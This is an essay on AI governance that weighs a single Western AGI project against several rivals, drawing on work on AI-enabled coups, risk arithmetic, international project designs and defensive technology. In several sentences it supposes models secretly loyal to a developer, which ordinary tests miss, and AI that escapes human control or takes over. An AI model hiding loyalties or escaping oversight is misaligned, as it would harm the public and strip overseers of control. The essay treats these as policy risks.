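Every ruler depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer them, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for it all, and any of these people can refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but its members got inside and voted to lift the decree within three hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

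Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with less help from other people. If AI systems did the work of the army and the civil service, a leader could have engineers build them to obey the leader personally. Someone who controlled a model's training might also give it a secret loyalty that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. If that model helped to build the next one, the loyalty could spread to later models, including those the armed forces buy. A few people inside a developer might also keep its best models to themselves. They would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while anyone trying to stop them relied on weaker systems.

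Economic restraints on the powerful would weaken too. American steelworkers could form a strong union because the mills couldn't run without them. In Olson's account, a settled bandit leaves people enough to live on because he taxes what they produce. A ruler who could tax AI-run factories instead would lose little by neglecting the people.

A coup of this kind would be much easier if armies and ministries had already given AI systems the jobs where refusing to take part matters most. Legislators still have time to set conditions before that happens. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. Several developers would help, because one company's experts can examine another's models and an army can avoid buying everything from one supplier.

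Rivalry between developers protects the public better against a company's chief executive than against a head of government, who can buy from all of them. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the most detailed comparison in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. Nearly all the Western projects are American.

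Centralising AI development in one project would reduce racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit is smaller than it looks. A government could instead regulate several companies, and competition gives each company some reason to examine the others' systems and publish safety research.

Merging the projects could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen it, leaving more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. A large state project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And an American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to use the lead to pause.

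Merging AI projects would have mixed effects on information security, which here mainly means preventing the theft of trained models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. In an invented example, a foreign spy agency has a 20% chance of stealing a model from a single project, or an independent 10% chance with each of three smaller projects. It would then have a 27% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. Three projects would be safer than one only if each kept its risk below about 7%. Hadshar and Davidson expect that the US government could provide or require good enough security for several projects.

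They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer people outside it would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be left with weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president has limited time to divide between projects. Its founders could require it to license its models widely and submit to checks and balances. But its overseers could later reverse those policies, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers whatever its policies are.

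Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guess that it would be harmful on balance because of the danger from concentrated power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Part of Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single project has weakened since they wrote it. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit how fast the companies move. Still, this does little to help the case for a single project, because an administration that won't regulate five companies is unlikely to impose strong checks on a project of its own. Hadshar and Davidson also note that good versions of the two arrangements are probably correlated, since both depend on the US government doing a good job.

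### Living at someone's sufferance

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, objects to a dominant project even if the people running it mean well. A project powerful enough to take over the world would leave every other country, organisation and person at its mercy. This would be bad in itself, just as slavery is bad even under a kind master. An international coalition would be better than one company or country, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it would still lack legitimacy without the consent of its citizens, who might have little time to consent if AI was advancing quickly.

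The essay also explains how power could corrupt such a project. Most people and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Over time this pressure changes what they want, because pretending to be good is hard to keep up. Someone with enough power escapes the pressure, because nobody can punish them and their subordinates hide bad news. The people most willing to do wrong for power are also more likely to have obtained it.

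Cotton-Barratt thinks that even three projects would be much better than one. Each could punish another that behaved badly. Because they would compete to sell their services, everyone else would also have capable AI, which would give them the bargaining power to demand evidence that the models weren't secretly loyal to their developers. This protection would fail if the three colluded. A private agreement to slow down is therefore more worrying than it first appears, because it would give developers practice at the kind of cooperation that could later let them stop checking one another.

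Cotton-Barratt made the essay one-sided on purpose, and acknowledges that a single project might still be the best available option because it could make high safety standards easier to maintain.

### More projects, more chances of disaster

Critics of having several projects argue that each one adds another chance of building an AI that escapes control. If one such AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, avoiding it requires every project to keep its AI under control.

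Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that three projects all avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.3%, almost three times the risk from a single project. This increase doesn't depend on racing. If competition also made each project hurry, as most of the economic models predict, each project's chance would be higher than 5%.

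Independence is a strong assumption, because the leading developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all three projects would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 5%, the same as for one project. The actual risk is probably between 5% and the figure for independent projects. It also depends on how many models each project trains, since one project that trained ten new models would take more risks than three projects that trained one each.

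Defenders of having several projects reply that one project's success can make up for another's failure. A developer that found a reliable way to control advanced AI could share it, and its AI systems could help contain a rival's escaped model. But the other two projects would have to contain about two in every three failures to bring the total risk of catastrophe down to 5%, the same as for a single project. If they contained half, each project's chance of causing a catastrophe would fall to 2.5% and the total to 7.3%.

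A rival's ability to protect people from another developer's dangerous AI depends on the kind of attack. A prepared rival might well be able to shut an escaped model out of computer systems, but a well-behaved AI elsewhere might not save many people from an engineered virus. Sharing a safety method could prevent both kinds of failure, but a developer may hesitate to give competitors a method that also improves its own products.

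### Weighing lost control against seized power

This table compares the two dangers in a simple example, and all its figures are invented. "Lost control" means an AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, and "seized power" means a small group uses AI to take over.

| | Chance of lost control | Chance of seized power | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One project** | 5% | 20% | 24% |
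| **Several rivals** | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| **One project with stronger checks** | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |
| **Several rivals under a common rule** | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

For one project, the chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, which leaves a 24% chance of at least one. Several rivals have the same total risk because their figures are the same two numbers reversed, so a small change in any of the four numbers changes which option is safer. If stronger checks cut the single project's risk of seized power from 20% to 15%, it becomes safer by almost five percentage points. If a common rule instead halves the rivals' risk of lost control, they become safer by almost ten. Nobody can estimate these chances to within five percentage points, so confidence in either answer has to be based on something other than a calculation like this.

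The 24% estimate also depends on the two dangers being independent. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* gave a good reason to doubt this. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with enormous authority, and they can't easily have other people supervise it. A coup attempt would therefore make it much easier for an AI with aims of its own to take over.

With these numbers, the connection barely changes the total. The combined risk would be 20% if every case of lost control in a single project happened during a coup attempt, and 25% if the two never happened together. But the connection matters a great deal for deciding what to do. Preventing coups would remove both dangers if all the lost-control cases came from coup attempts, but would leave a 5% risk of lost control if the two were independent.

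Adding the chances together also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would do twice as much harm as a permanent dictatorship should prefer one project, because its expected harm is 2 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30, compared with 2 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45 for several rivals. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would do twice as much harm should prefer several rivals by the same margin.

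Many critics think that Hadshar and Davidson give too little weight to the risk of humans losing control of AI. They put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say they have not modelled the trade-off. Critics add that a dictator has to control the AI to rule through it, so the more likely humans are to lose control, the less it matters who was in charge. This is a serious weakness in the case against centralising, but it supports a single project only if that project would be more careful than several rivals, and a state project built to beat China might not be.

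In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts placed both competitive races and the centralisation of power among the five most severe. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from racing at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

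The experts then considered a future in which organisations and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks. They still put the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power above 10%, but their estimate for racing fell to between 5% and 10%. This suggests they thought the risk from racing was easier to reduce, which slightly favours several regulated rivals over one project. But their figures can't replace the invented ones in the table, because Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less serious than losing control of AI or of the government. The same event could also belong to both categories.

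### A few projects under one regulator

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could keep several developers but prevent them from racing by requiring each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Some of their critics reply that giving one body the power to decide who trains what, and when, effectively centralises AI.

The critics are right to some extent about safety, since the regulator could limit the number of chances of disaster almost as well as a single project could. But the power to stop a developer is different from the power to use its models. A corrupt regulator would have no AI of its own, so it would need help from at least one developer, and the others would have the skills to notice. This protection is weakest against whoever appoints the regulator. A president could have the regulator approve only loyal companies' models, and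 would then control something close to a single project.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a similar mixture, in which public, private and open-source development compete under independent oversight bodies that can compel people to hand over evidence. It also warns that too much central authority creates a single point of failure. Letting courts review the regulator's decisions could reduce that danger, though the antitrust cases show how slow such review could be.

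### One project that nobody fully controls

Another possibility is a single project with divided control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and emergency plans, including one for an attempt to seize power from inside. These measures would work better against a rogue employee than against the project's leaders, who could dismiss the auditors. Restraining the leaders requires someone outside their control to hold part of the power.

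The philosopher William MacAskill describes how governments might do this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would forbid any other frontier training on their territory and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other eight founders could therefore block a major decision that the United States wanted.

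Votes alone wouldn't stop a country from taking over the data centres on its soil, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Only half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt its trained models and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking a model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

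These safeguards are ingenious, but they would be hardest to rely on when the stakes were highest. A model has to be unlocked to run, and soldiers could seize the building while the model was running. The shutdown switches are meant for that situation, but they would work only if the host country hadn't already found and disabled them. A switch that any founder can use also lets each founder blackmail the others.

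The model for this plan is Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own and run a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI, like satellites, would mainly have commercial uses. But a member that took over Intelsat would have gained only a communications network, while one that took over an AGI project could gain a decisive advantage over every other member.

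MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over an American one or regulated private companies, although slow decisions and concentrated power remain concerns. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a similar partnership between the United States and its allies, which could have priority access to the most advanced chips. It acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Dividing control within a project partly makes up for the loss of rivals, but outsiders would still have no other project to turn to.

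### Spreading capabilities instead of limiting projects

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on making everyone outside the leading AI project harder to dominate. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, better vaccines and air filters that stop the spread of disease. In a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which superintelligent AI takes over the world, he objected that the leading AI becomes vastly more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that people with good AI of their own could use it to protect their computers, their health and their ability to tell truth from propaganda.

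This argument is strongest against a plan to give one benevolent project enough power to stop all dangerous projects. If that project's AI or its leaders had the wrong aims, nobody else would be strong enough to resist. Spreading defences would also help against dangers unrelated to AI, so governments could start without first deciding how many AI projects there should be.

It is hard to spread AI capabilities without also spreading the means of attack, because a model with legitimate uses can often be used for attacks too. Developers can limit this danger by renting out access and refusing suspicious requests, but then the public depends on their permission. If developers publish a model's parameters instead, people no longer need permission, but the developers can no longer refuse suspicious requests. Vaccines and air filters protect people without giving them the means of attack, so sharing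 these is a better starting point than giving unrestricted access to the most capable models.

Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which one project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and many private companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. This would limit the number of dangerous training runs while giving customers a choice. But the companies would all depend on one supplier, and Cotton-Barratt worries that whoever licenses the companies would still be a single point of control.

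### Would several rivals stay level?

The case for several rivals assumes that the rivalry will last. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rising costs alone would leave only one developer. Suppose training a frontier model costs 100 and the whole market is worth 250. Two developers that split the market equally would each take in 125 and make a profit, while three would each take in about 83 and lose money. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, but a second one can survive as long as the market is worth more than twice the cost of training.

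AI that speeds up its own development is a greater threat to the balance. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer three months behind the leader trails by 3.5 points. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leader could gain 35 points in the three months before its rival sped up too, as much as the index recently rose in two and a half years. The rival would still be only three months behind, but the leader might be able to do things that nobody else could defend against.

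The calculation probably exaggerates the danger. AI researchers still need chips to run their experiments, so a shortage of computing power would limit the speed-up. Employees also change companies, and a rival can learn a lot from seeing which of the leader's products work. The leading developers' public models remained close in capability in 2026 even though AI was already helping to build their successors, though their unreleased models may have been further apart.

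Hadshar and Davidson fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world, and suggest several ways to prevent one. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. The law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell its competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips.

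Unlike a fixed delay, the last rule limits the gap in capability however fast AI advances. If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, competitors would receive models about a year old. If it grew tenfold in a month, the models would be only a month old. The rule would also reduce the reward for racing ahead. But more organizations would have powerful models, which makes theft and accidents more likely, and the rule would work only if legislators passed it while the leader still had to obey them.
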